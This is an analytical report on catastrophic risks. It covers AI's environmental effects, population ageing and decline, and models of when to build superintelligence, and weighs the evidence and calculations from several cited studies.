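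But finding a vessel protects fish only if a coastguard or court acts on the information. Pérez-Ortiz points out that monitoring can also change how authorities enforce rules and watch local people, which can create conflict. She adds that environmental AI relies heavily on satellite images, while soil health and interactions between species get less attention. Both can decline even where a forest looks intact from space.

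### Systemic environmental risks

Schön and colleagues wrote their assessment in December 2025 for SERI, a project on AI's systemic and existential risks that the German government funds. They use "systemic environmental risk" for harm that arises mainly from AI's place in farming, industry and public life, not from the resources it consumes directly. Such harm can spread between sectors and may be irreversible. Their framework has three levels:

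| Level | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Structural conditions | The circumstances in which companies develop AI | Concentrated power, weak regulation, commercial pressure, opaque systems |
| Amplification mechanisms | The ways harm spreads or grows | Rebound effects, dependence on earlier choices, algorithmic bias, too much faith in digital solutions |
| Impacts | The damage people can observe | Pollution, depleted resources, lost local knowledge, weaker ecosystems and communities |

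Pérez-Ortiz's farming example shows how the levels connect. A few companies own the data and machinery (a structural condition). The companies design tools for large, uniform fields, and farmers who have bought them keep planting crops that suit the tools (a mechanism). The region then grows fewer crop varieties and supports fewer insects and birds (an impact).

The framework is based mostly on judgement. The three authors built it from a narrative review, in which researchers choose and interpret sources without a strict protocol for including them, and one author selected the sources. The authors also interviewed six people, two for each of the case studies on farming and biodiversity, oil and gas, and waste management. They state that the interviews illustrate the framework and are not evidence for it.

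The interviews were unlikely to show that the framework was wrong, because the authors based their questions on it and sorted the answers into categories drawn from it. Their literature search used terms such as "systemic risk" and "rebound effect", which are more likely to find papers about harm than about benefits. They acknowledge that their focus on risks may make the assessment seem pessimistic about technology. The assessment is useful as a checklist of things to investigate, but it can't show which mechanisms matter most or whether AI harms the environment on balance.

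By contrast, their chapter on AI's direct footprint contains many measurements and company figures, including those on metals and water above. That evidence does not strengthen the claims about systemic risk.

Definitions of "systemic" also differ. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) proposes four criteria: the scale of the damage, collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual harms, possible irreversibility, and complex connections that let damage spread. Data-centre emissions are large in scale and long-lasting, but they fit the second criterion poorly because each tonne does roughly the same harm wherever it comes from. A shift of whole regions to monoculture would fit better but is much less certain.

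### The argument for planet-centred AI

In a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Pérez-Ortiz argues that existing approaches to responsible AI are right to protect people from harm but often overlook the environment. To complement them, she proposes "planet-centred AI", which would treat ecosystems and long-term effects as design goals from the start. Developers could still use standard methods for simple, well-defined problems.

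She argues that machine learning usually works best when the problem has a fixed goal, the future resembles the training data and success is easy to score, as when adjusting a wind farm's turbines to produce more power. Conserving a forest doesn't meet these conditions, because people disagree about the goal, the climate is changing, and any intervention alters how people use the land. She concludes that developers who ignore these wider effects will tend to make unstable systems worse.

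Her best support for part of this argument is an audit of Twitter, now X. The audit found that a ranking system built to increase engagement amplified hostile posts about other groups, and that users did not prefer the political posts it chose for them. This is good evidence that optimising a narrow measure can produce results people don't want, but it is not direct evidence about ecosystems.

She claims that AI systems designed without regard to systemic consequences are more likely to increase instability than to reduce it, and she presents this claim as falsifiable. To test it, researchers would need to define instability, collect a fair sample of AI systems, and compare those designed with wider effects in mind to those that were not. Her examples are not such a sample. She also cites Schön and colleagues for several steps of her argument, so the two works are not independent evidence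 for the same conclusion.

### From environmental damage to AI risk

The evidence that climate change and ecosystem loss make AI more dangerous is much weaker. The main suggested routes are conflict, strained budgets, weaker cooperation between states, and pressure to use AI in a hurry.

The pathway through conflict has the strongest evidence for its first step, the link from climate change to conflict. Kemp reports that climate change can trigger or worsen conflict where governments are weak or ethnic divisions are deep, though researchers don't know whether this would hold at higher temperatures. He gives the example of Caracol, a Mayan city-state that went through two similar droughts. It handled one with few signs of trouble, but the other coincided with a lasting crisis, when war and inequality had already weakened the city. The droughts' effects seem to have depended on the state of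 the society, although comparing two droughts in one city can't prove this.

The second step, from conflict to dangerous AI, also has some support. The war in Ukraine has sped up the development of drones that can keep following a target when the enemy jams their radio link. But climate change did not cause that war. The research on climate and conflict doesn't cover the effects on AI, so the full route from climate change to dangerous AI is still a conjecture.

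Even if both steps are real, the combined effect could be small. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a major war in some decade is 10%, and that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% without such a war and 2% with one. The overall chance of an AI catastrophe is then 1.1%. That chance rises to 1.11% if climate change raises the chance of war to 11%, and to 1.2% if climate change doubles the chance of war to 20%. Climate change would therefore have to raise the risk of war a great deal to have much effect on AI risk by this route.

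Natural disasters would probably hinder government work on AI risk more by taking up the time of ministers and senior officials than by straining budgets. Bales described this kind of exhaustion in his model of an AI polycrisis. The insurer Munich Re put losses from natural disasters in 2024 at about $320 billion, but Britain started what is now its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, with £100 million. Most rich countries could afford that even after a very bad year.

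Environmental damage could make governments cooperate less, for example by causing disputes over water or migration. Kemp thinks conflict could also arise if some states spray reflective particles to cool the planet. But shared danger can also lead governments to cooperate, as it did over the ozone layer. Nobody has a good estimate of which effect is stronger or how much either would change negotiations about AI.

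Finally, climate damage could lead governments to adopt AI too hastily. A government facing repeated floods and failed harvests might let software decide who gets aid, or buy systems without testing them properly. Kemp notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, now counts human responses as a source of climate risk. Adopting AI in a hurry to cope with climate damage would be one such response.

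COVID-19 provides a partial precedent. After the pandemic forced England to cancel school exams in 2020, the exam regulator used a statistical formula to set grades. The formula lowered nearly 40% of the grades teachers had proposed for A-levels, the exams that decide university places. As in this route, a crisis led officials to rely on a poorly accepted system. But the system was much simpler than modern AI, and the government abandoned it within days.

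Environmental damage could also slow the growth of AI. In 2021, during Taiwan's worst drought in over half a century, the government stopped irrigating some farmland while chipmakers bought truckloads of water. The drought had little effect on chip production, but a longer one might reduce it. The IEA reports that communities are opposing data centres partly because of their environmental impact, and that combatants have targeted data centres in conflict zones. Slower AI growth would reduce some AI risks if it gave people time to prepare, which depends on the order in which risks arrive.

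There is even less direct evidence that biodiversity loss affects AI risk than there is for climate change. It could do so by raising food prices, spreading disease or weakening governments, but these are the same indirect routes as for climate change, with an extra step at the start.

Kemp combines several of these dangers in a scenario he calls speculative. In 2075 the world is 4°C warmer, partly because machine learning raised demand for power. A hurricane hits New York, and NATO begins spraying particles to cool the planet. This worsens international tensions and adds to unrest in societies already full of AI-made disinformation. Nuclear war follows, and the nuclear winter ends the spraying, so temperatures rise sharply. New pandemics, an escaped strain of smallpox and a shortage of accessible fossil fuels prevent recovery, and the last person dies in New Zealand.

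The scenario shows how a society could fail through a series of separate problems, and Kemp uses it to argue that no single hazard is an existential risk by itself. It is not a forecast. A scenario with eight steps, each with an even chance of following from the one before, has a probability of about 0.4%. Other scenarios could lead to the same end, so this figure is not the total risk of extinction. AI has a limited part in this scenario. It adds to warming and spreads disinformation, but climate damage never makes the AI itself more dangerous.

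Researchers could test some of these routes more directly by comparing public agencies that recently dealt with a major disaster with similar agencies that did not. They could check which agencies bought more AI systems, skipped more tests or kept fewer people in charge of decisions. Because disasters strike partly by chance, this comparison would be fairer than most. It would show whether disasters lead to hasty use of AI, but not whether hasty use leads to catastrophe.

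### Whether the net effects are known

The table gives the evidence for each link and whether its overall direction is known.

| Link | Evidence | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI's electricity use and hardware → climate | Electricity use partly measured; emissions and future use modelled | Harmful; small but growing |
| AI in oil and gas → climate | Company forecasts; global effect conjectured | Probably harmful; size unknown |
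| AI-driven economic growth → energy demand | Modelled | More energy use; effect on emissions depends on the fuel |
| AI used to save energy and cut emissions → climate | Measured at some sites; global totals modelled | Helpful before rebound effects; uncertain after them |
| All of AI's effects → climate | Modelled in parts | Not known |
| Mining, water and land for AI → nature | Local damage measured; AI's share estimated | Harmful; small globally, sometimes serious locally |
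| AI in farming → nature | Field results measured; regional effects conjectured | Not known |
| AI in conservation → nature | Detection measured; benefit to species often not | Helpful where authorities act on it |
| Climate damage → conflict | Measured under some conditions | Harmful where governments are weak or societies divided |
| Climate and ecosystem damage → AI risk | Conjectured | Not known; plausible effects in both directions |

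The effect in the first row is the most certain, but not the most important for the climate overall. AI-driven growth, rebound effects and energy savings could each change emissions by more than data centres do, and they partly offset one another. The IEA also finds that energy policy and technology will affect energy demand far more than AI-driven growth will. Data centres can do the same work on wind power as on coal, and governments have a large influence over which kind companies build.

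## AI and population ageing and decline

AI is linked more directly to population change than to climate change or biodiversity loss, because it can do work that a shrinking workforce no longer can. It might also do some of the research that a smaller population would leave undone, and it might change how many children people have. How much these effects matter depends partly on how fast populations age and shrink, which demographers dispute.

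### When the world's population will peak

The UN's latest population projections, *World Population Prospects 2024*, were published in July 2024 by its Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA). They put the chance that the world's population will peak this century at 80%, compared with about 30% a decade earlier. The central projection has the peak in the mid-2080s. The next edition was due in 2026, but budget cuts have delayed it until 2027, according to *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*, a newsletter article about the UN.

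Populations age long before they decline. UN DESA expects people aged 80 and over to outnumber infants by the mid-2030s, and people aged 65 and over to outnumber children under 18 by the late 2070s. In about 100 countries, however, the working-age population will keep growing until at least 2054.

The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the peak will come much sooner. In *Terra Incognita* (2026), they argue that humanity has probably already fallen below replacement fertility, the births per woman needed to keep a population stable without migration. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, the UN puts fertility at 2.23 births per woman in 2026. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick use recent birth registrations to revise this down to at most 2.19. They put global replacement at about 2.20, above the usual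 figure of 2.1, because death rates and the ratio of boys to girls vary between countries. They admit that the 0.01 difference is within the margin of error.

| Projection | Peak population | Year of peak | Population in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN, central | 10.3 billion | 2084 | 10.2 billion |
| UN, low birth rates | about 8.9 billion | 2053 | 7.0 billion |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | about 9 billion | about 2056 | – |

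Recent data suggest that population will follow a lower path than the UN's central projection. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that 37 countries recorded 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. These figures imply that the UN had projected about 17.7 million births in those countries, only 13% of the world's total, so the shortfall is weak evidence about the rest of the world. China's birth rate in 2025 was 5.6 per 1,000 people. The UN had projected 6.2 in its central scenario and 4.7 in its low one, according to *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie.

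Much of the dispute is about countries where fertility is already very low. The UN assumes that fertility there will partly recover as gender equality and opportunities for young people improve. Pielke's *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse than You Think* quotes Fernández-Villaverde's reply that this "does not make a lot of sense". His strongest example is South Korea, where the UN had predicted 350,000 births in 2023. Thompson's *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* puts the actual number at 230,000. South Korea's fertility rate has since risen two years in a row, but only to around 0.8 children per woman.

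The UN has forecast total population more accurately. In 1984 it predicted when the world would reach eight billion people to within a few months. But that forecast covered 38 years, while the 2024 projections extend 76 years to 2100, when almost everyone alive will have been born after they were published. The UN has also cut its projection for 2100, from 11.2 billion in the 2015 edition to 10.2 billion. Another cut seems likely, though Wood Mackenzie doesn't expect the projection to fall as far as the low scenario.

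### Why low birth rates are hard to reverse

Population momentum makes a population slow to respond to a change in birth rates. In their book *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso make the separate claim that very low birth rates don't recover. Their later paper, *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (2026), sets out the evidence more fully.

They rely mainly on cohort fertility, the average number of children that women born in a given year have over their lives. Yearly birth rates can fall just because women are having children later, and rise again when the delay ends, but cohort fertility doesn't depend on timing. The paper's main finding, quoted in Sex, Drugs and Economics' blog post *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026), is that cohort fertility has fallen below 1.9 in 24 countries in the Human Fertility Database, and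 no later cohort in any of them has reached 2.1.

Even coercion has had little lasting effect on fertility. Romania banned abortion in 1966 and made modern contraception almost unobtainable. The yearly birth rate jumped, but women did not have more children over their lifetimes.

Helping more people become parents would not be enough, either. Geruso and Spears (2025), in *Childless or Child-fewer?*, compared recent cohorts in rich countries with women born twenty years earlier. Average fertility had fallen by 0.25 children per woman, with 38% of the fall due to more childlessness and 62% due to mothers having fewer children. In 12 of the 31 countries, mothers in the latest cohort had fewer than 2.1 children on average, so the population would eventually shrink even if every woman had as many children as these mothers did, on average.

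*Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, 2022) disputes the expectation that groups with large families will reverse the decline because their children also tend to have large families. Suppose couples in such a group have four children each, but only 40% of the children go on to have large families. Each couple then produces 1.6 people who continue the pattern, so the group shrinks. Birth rates in high-fertility groups are also falling.

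None of this shows a threshold like the one in a murky lake. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick write that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1. In the ball-and-cup picture, the ball is on a flat table, where nothing holds it in place or rolls it back. Fertility could recover, but the longer it stays low, the smaller the population becomes. At 1.5 births per woman, each generation is 44% smaller than the one two generations earlier, and a return to replacement fertility would hold the population at its smaller size. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) finds that any stable population in the distant future would depend on when such a recovery began.

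The evidence is limited because the 24 countries are mostly rich and the data cover only a few decades; the youngest women in the database were born in 1979. The countries also share many of the same economic and cultural changes, so they do not amount to 24 independent tests. The baby boom after the Second World War shows that birth rates can rise a great deal without anyone planning it.

In *The Depopulation Panic*, a review of *After the Spike*, Sciubba (2026) accepts the depopulation trend but criticises the book's approach. She argues that nobody makes population policy for the whole planet, and that the book convinces readers that depopulation is bad without telling them what to do about it. She reasonably calls for more research on housing costs, childcare rules and workplaces that discourage parental leave. The failure of past programmes doesn't show that a much larger one would fail,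 although Singapore has committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for 2026, after its fertility rate fell to 0.87.

### Jones's model of growth with fewer people

The economic case for worrying about depopulation is that fewer people means fewer new ideas. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, studies this in models where living standards rise because people discover things. The simplest version is:

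g = νN^λ A^(−β)

Here A is the stock of knowledge, g is its yearly growth rate and N is the number of people. The constant ν sets the scale. λ measures how much extra people help, and is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows.

Suppose the population shrinks at a steady rate η. Starting from knowledge A0 and growth g0, the equation gives:

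(A/A0)^β = 1 + (βg0/(λη)) × (1 − e^(−ληt))

As time t passes, the last bracket approaches 1, so knowledge approaches a ceiling:

A = A0(1 + βg0/(λη))^(1/β)

With β = 3, λ = 1, and both g0 and η at 1% a year, the ceiling on knowledge is the cube root of 4, or about 1.59, times its starting level. Growth is limited because a population shrinking by 1% a year will do only as much work over its entire future as today's population would do in 100 years.

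Other values change the ceiling but don't remove it. If knowledge initially grows at 2% a year, it ends 91% higher. If ideas get no harder to find (β close to zero), it ends at about 2.7 times its starting level. In Jones's words, living standards "stagnate for a population that vanishes". He also finds that a society that waits too long to adopt the best policies can stay trapped in this decline even after adopting them. This is the closest thing to a tipping point in the research on population decline, but it comes from a model, not observation.

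AI changes the result if it adds research effort of its own. If M is the number of people needed to do the research that AI does, total effort is N + M. In this illustration, M starts at 1% of human effort and grows by 3% a year, and knowledge starts at 100.

| Years from now | Shrinking population | Knowledge, constant population | Knowledge, shrinking population | Knowledge, shrinking population plus AI |
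|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61 | 136 | 130 | 130 |
| 100 | 37 | 159 | 143 | 146 |
| 200 | 14 | 191 | 153 | 197 |
| 300 | 5 | 215 | 157 | 440 |

AI makes little difference for a century but overtakes human effort after about 115 years, and knowledge eventually grows at a steady 1% a year. AI research that stayed at a fixed level would also let knowledge grow without limit, though ever more slowly. AI capabilities are currently improving far faster than 3% a year, so AI could overtake human effort much sooner.

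The calculation assumes that AI can do everything researchers do. If research always needs some human work, having fewer people still slows it. Suppose effort is instead N^(1−a) × M^a, where a is AI's share in the work. With people declining at 1% a year and AI growing at 3%, total effort grows only if a is above 25%. If only people can do one essential step, AI can speed up the other steps, but the ceiling applies again. The calculation also assumes that someone keeps paying for the computers and electricity, and that people benefit from what AI discovers.

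Besides AI, a larger share of people working in research could also prevent Jones's result, at least for a long time. N in Jones's model stands for the whole population, but full-time researchers make up only a little over 0.1% of it. A tenfold rise in that share would offset a population decline of 1% a year for about 230 years.

Depopulation would do little for the climate. In *Is Less Really More?*, Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues (2025) conclude that population decline will start too late to help with today's climate problem, and estimate that the resulting loss of innovation is large enough to matter. If people eventually remove more greenhouse gases than they emit, a smaller population could even leave the planet warmer.

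### Evidence that ageing leads to automation

The best evidence that ageing speeds up automation comes from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *Demographics and Automation* (2022). They argue that middle-aged workers do most manual factory work, so a shortage of them gives companies a reason to buy robots.

They compared industrial robot adoption in about 50 countries between 1993 and 2014 with ageing, measured as the change in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to those aged 21 to 55. They predicted ageing from birth rates between 1950 and 1985, before most robots existed, because robots could themselves affect ageing by influencing who stays in a country or moves there.

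A rise of ten percentage points in the ratio was associated with about 0.9 more robots per thousand workers, while the average increase was about 3 per thousand. Ageing alone accounted for roughly 35% of the variation between countries. If the United States had aged like Germany, the gap in robot adoption between the two countries would have been about a quarter smaller. Within the United States, areas that aged faster were more likely to have companies that install robots.

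Using birth rates from the 1950s makes this evidence stronger than an ordinary correlation, but countries with low birth rates then may have differed in other ways that encouraged automation. The results also concern factory robots, whereas current AI is mostly used for office work. Older people can often stay productive in office jobs, so a shortage of middle-aged workers may matter less there. Wood Mackenzie expects shrinking workforces to encourage investment in AI, which would raise demand for electricity and minerals, but this is a consultancy's forecast.

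### From labour shortages to AI risk

A labour shortage could increase AI risk by making governments and companies adopt AI sooner and rely on it more. A hospital that can't find nurses may start using an AI system it would otherwise have tested for another year. South Korea's armed forces shrank by about a fifth in six years, to 450,000 in 2025, largely because fewer young men were reaching conscription age. The country is developing AI-run unmanned systems partly to make up for the missing troops.

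If ageing societies rely on AI for essential work, workers would lose economic and political leverage, which could speed up the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Acemoglu and Restrepo found one sign of this in factories, where workers' share of income in the industries that were easiest to automate fell relative to other industries as countries aged.

But a shortage of workers also gives them more bargaining power until machines can replace them. After the Black Death, labourers in England won higher wages despite laws meant to keep wages down. Wages in an ageing country might therefore rise for years before AI weakens workers' position. Retired people already have little power in the workplace, but they vote in large numbers and depend on public pensions, so an older electorate might insist on a share of the income from AI.

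Ageing may also reduce some harms from AI. Software that replaces 100 workers does less damage where 100 people are retiring with nobody to take their jobs. In countries where the workforce is still growing, the same software could leave young people unemployed. UN DESA says these countries have limited time to benefit from their large working-age populations. If AI helps an ageing country pay for pensions and care, the government will have more money to deal with other risks.

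Good evidence therefore supports the first step of this route for robots but not for AI, and the later steps are mostly conjecture. Ageing may add little if AI becomes cheap enough for companies to adopt even when they can easily hire people.

### Whether AI could change birth rates

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect very low fertility to last but say that AI could change this. They don't predict in which direction.

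There is some evidence on how automating work affects families and births, but it concerns robots rather than AI. Massimo Anelli, Osea Giuntella and Luca Stella studied American regions in *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility*. In regions more exposed to robots, men's earnings fell relative to women's, and divorce and cohabitation increased. Births within marriage fell and births outside it rose, leaving the overall birth rate about the same. AI might have a different effect because it threatens different jobs, including many that women do.

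Higher incomes from AI might help people afford children, and shorter working hours would give them time. Singapore's experience suggests that money alone does little to raise birth rates. If Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are right that long education and demanding careers make it harder to have a third child, AI's effect would depend on how it changes those careers. Parents might invest less in qualifications that AI had made worthless, or compete even harder for the few good jobs left.

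AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners, could reduce births by making people less likely to look for a human partner. In *Counterfeit Connections*, a 2025 survey by Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute, about one in five American adults said they had chatted with an AI that simulates a romantic partner. In a four-week trial with 981 people in 2025, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI found that those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and socialised less. The researchers did not control how much each person used the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. Neither study tracked relationships over several years or measured births.

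The childlessness figures suggest a rough limit on this effect. If 17% of women are childless and mothers have 1.9 children on average, the fertility rate is 1.58. If AI companions left another 5% of women childless, the rate would fall to 1.48. That drop would be serious for a country already far below replacement, but small compared with the decline that began almost everywhere long before AI companions existed.

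### Whether ageing and decline are catastrophic

Many demographers regard low fertility as a policy problem that governments can manage. Guillaume Marois and Wolfgang Lutz of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) agree with Geruso and Spears that low fertility is likely to last. But they argue that education, employment and productivity matter more than the number of births, and that governments should adapt pension systems and labour markets instead of aiming for 2.1 children per woman, IIASA reports. In China, which is ageing very quickly, they find no major rise before 2070 in the number of dependants per worker once they account for productivity (Nater 2026, in *Experts*).

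Suppose 100 workers now support themselves and 50 other people, and will one day have to support themselves and 100 others. Each worker must then produce a third more to keep everyone's living standards the same. If productivity grows by 1% a year, that takes about 29 years. Living standards would stop rising for a generation, which is a serious loss but not a collapse.

The best reply is that the example assumes productivity will keep growing. In Jones's model, population decline stops that growth, so adapting works for a few decades but not for centuries. Education can't make up for a shrinking population forever, because people can spend only so many years in school. Immigration can help individual countries but doesn't add to the world's population.

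Geruso and Spears (2023) add that a very small population could die out from a threat that a larger one would survive. This danger is real but distant. At 1.5 births per woman and 30 years per generation, the population would take about 240 years to fall from nine billion to 900 million, which is similar to the world's population in the eighteenth century, and about 950 years to fall to one million. That leaves a long time for birth rates to recover or technology to change.

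Population decline caused by fewer births doesn't kill anyone, so it doesn't meet a threshold based on deaths, even if the population falls by far more than a tenth. It could count as an existential risk only if it caused permanent stagnation, and AI that can do research makes that less likely. For this century, ageing is better classed as a risk factor, because it strains public budgets and may increase reliance on AI.

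Calling population decline a catastrophe could also do harm. Sciubba points out that alarm about overpopulation helped expand family planning, but also led to forced sterilisations, including those of some 300,000 women in Peru in the 1990s. She fears that alarm about depopulation could lead governments to restrict contraception and push women out of work.

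## Whether the order and timing of risks matters

A state risk lasts as long as some condition does, so it adds up over time. For example, every decade in which countries keep nuclear weapons brings another chance of nuclear war. A transition risk comes from passing through a change and ends when the change is over. Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called a transition risk a "step risk". *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, where the operation is dangerous once but the untreated disease might kill the patient on any day.

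If a safe superintelligence could end other dangers, the order in which technologies arrive would matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe when it arrives, and a new biotechnology has a 3% chance. If the biotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the total risk is 12.7%. If AI comes first and makes the biotechnology harmless, the total is 10%. But hurrying AI leaves less time to make it safe. If the hurry raises the risk from AI above 12.7%, it is more dangerous for AI to come first.

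### When waiting helps

A simple model captures the trade-off between the danger of waiting and the danger of the transition:

survival = e^(−hT) × (1 − p(T))

Here T is the number of years until advanced AI arrives, h is the yearly background risk that AI would remove, and p(T) is the chance that AI arriving at that time causes a catastrophe. The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance of surviving the transition. Differentiating with respect to T gives:

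change in survival per year of delay = e^(−hT) × (yearly fall in p − h(1 − p))

Delay therefore helps only if p falls each year by more than h(1 − p). If h is 0.1% and p is 10%, p has to fall by more than 0.09 percentage points a year. We multiply h by (1 − p) because a catastrophe during the wait adds no loss in the cases where AI would have caused one anyway.

Suppose safety research cuts the remaining AI risk by a tenth every year. Each year of waiting then removes less risk than the last, and at some point waiting longer stops helping.

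| Yearly background risk that AI would remove | AI risk at which waiting stops helping | Best wait if AI risk starts at 10% | Best wait if AI risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 44 years | 59 years |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 22 years | 38 years |
| 1% | 9% | 1 year | 17 years |

If AI would end only half of the background danger, h is half as large. If it would end none, h is zero and any fall in p justifies waiting. If AI would make other dangers worse, h is negative, and waiting could help even if AI became no safer.

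The model also assumes that people face the danger from AI only once. Gradual disempowerment would instead be a state risk, because it would continue for as long as society depended on AI. An earlier start would lengthen people's exposure to it, and AI would make the world safer only if it removed more danger each year than it added.

### How slow risks change the calculation

With climate change, h changes over time because greenhouse gases accumulate. The condition for waiting still applies, using each year's value of h. If h rose from 0.1% to 0.3% over some decades while p stayed near 10%, the fall in p needed to justify waiting another year would rise from 0.09 to 0.27 percentage points. Safety research that at first reduced p fast enough to justify waiting might no longer do so.

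Slow risks could also raise p itself, for instance by worsening conflict, though this link is still conjecture. Suppose research lowers p by 0.3 points a year while worsening conflict raises it by 0.25. Then p falls by only 0.05 points a year, so with h at 0.1% and p at 10%, waiting does harm even though the research is going well.

Both effects make delay more dangerous, but hurrying is not necessarily the right response, because governments can also cut emissions or settle disputes over water. Doing so lowers h and removes some of what raises p. Halving h halves the safety progress needed to justify another year of waiting.

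### McAleese's estimate

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He also guesses that each year of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, lowers that chance by one percentage point.

For other dangers he uses Toby Ord's estimates from *The Precipice*. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over a century at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and at about 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks together. With natural pandemics, McAleese's total for state risks is about 0.003% a year. One year of alignment research would therefore remove about 300 times as much risk as a year of waiting added. McAleese concludes that if these were the only other dangers,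 humanity could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without much accumulated risk. (At that rate it would add up to about 3%.)

New technologies matter more in McAleese's analysis. Ord estimates the risk this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen dangers caused by human activity, and 1 in 50 from other dangers caused by human activity. McAleese combines these into a risk of about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. He concludes that if the combined risk from other technologies is higher than AI risk, or rising, building superintelligence sooner might reduce the total risk.

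McAleese's inputs support delay more strongly than his conclusion does. He adds the risks correctly, but he compares 8% with 10%, which are both totals for a century, while the timing decision depends on how much risk one more year of waiting adds and removes. Spread evenly, the 8% is about 0.09% a year. With AI risk at 50%, waiting helps if that risk falls by more than about 0.045 percentage points a year, and McAleese assumes it falls by a full point. Even if the entire 8% were concentrated in a single decade, AI risk would have to fall by only about 0.44 points a year for waiting to help.

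The result still depends on two guesses and one person's estimates. Ord's 10% for AI covers the whole century and assumes that people work hard on safety, so it can't serve as p for a particular arrival date, and McAleese rightly makes a separate guess. He acknowledges that the figures for war and climate change cover only their direct contribution and leave out any effect they have on AI risk.

The most important guess is how much AI risk falls each year. Time alone doesn't make AI safer, and McAleese describes one way a delay could make it more dangerous. If computer hardware keeps getting cheaper during the delay, more organisations will be able to afford to build a superintelligence, including some with no safety staff.

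### Economic growth and existential risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, ask more broadly whether faster technological progress of every kind makes humanity more or less likely to survive. In their basic model, the yearly risk depends on the level of technology, so moving through a dangerous stage twice as fast halves the total risk from that stage. In one of their examples, the yearly risk is 0.1% and technology grows by 2% a year. Jumping ahead by ten years of progress raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65% to 65.7%.

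In the model, stopping at today's level of technology would keep the yearly risk at today's level, so a catastrophe would eventually be certain. But disarmament and improvements in disease monitoring could continue after growth stops, so the yearly risk might fall.

The argument for speed depends on later stages being safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that richer societies will give up more consumption for safety, so yearly existential risk could rise at first and then fall. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that some economists find in pollution. The curve is a result of their model, and no one has observed it for existential risk.

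For transition risk, their answer depends on how strongly speed increases danger. If the yearly risk is proportional to speed^ζ, the total risk of getting from one level of technology to another is proportional to speed^(ζ − 1), before any safety policy:

- If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference, because each new technology carries the same risk whenever it arrives.
- If ζ is 1.5, doubling the speed raises the total risk by about 41%.
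- If ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed cuts the total risk by about 29%.

Nobody has measured ζ for AI. A race that left developers no time to test their systems would probably push it above 1.

In the abstract of a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) report that total risk is typically lowest at a positive growth rate, which may be high. However, according to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business executives, if risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, there can be a point beyond which going faster is no longer safer.

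These results don't justify speeding up AI in particular. The main result is about speeding up all technology, including vaccines and other protection. In one of the 2024 paper's examples, dangerous technology speeds up but protection doesn't, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. The results with safety policy also assume that governments choose the best policy by their own standards, which the paper acknowledges may be far from true.

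### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom favors an earlier launch because he considers only the interests of people who already exist, some of whom would die of disease and old age during a delay. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, or a yearly death risk of 2.5%. He also assumes that after a successful launch, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and could expect to live about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, launching immediately gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching, unless the chance that AI kills everyone is above about 97%.

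The choice of date is less extreme. If AI risk again falls by a tenth every year, it is best under Bostrom's basic formula to wait until the risk reaches about 19%, which takes about nine years from a starting point of 50%. In the earlier table, where background risk was 0.1%, the best wait from 50% was 38 years, by which time AI risk was below 1%.

This difference is mainly about values. Individual deaths don't end humanity, so someone who cares mostly about future generations would leave them out of h. Bostrom writes in a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the website LessWrong that he would not argue that considering only existing people is the correct view. The result also depends on superintelligence being the only way to extend life so much. He finds that effective anti-ageing treatments from another source could justify waiting considerably longer.

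Bostrom's more detailed model assumes that safety research progresses fastest just after a sufficiently capable system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. In the model, the best strategy is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before wide deployment. This is plausible, but it depends on that assumption, and a developer can pause only if its competitors aren't about to overtake it. Bostrom says that the leading developers are only a few months apart. He also warns that a badly designed pause could move the work to less careful countries or into military programmes, in which case AI risk would not fall during the delay.

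### Whether AI would end the other dangers

Hurrying to build advanced AI makes sense only if it would remove other risks. McAleese derives this premise largely from definitions, by which an aligned superintelligence would not itself be dangerous and would be intelligent enough to eliminate all other dangers. But eliminating them takes more than intelligence.

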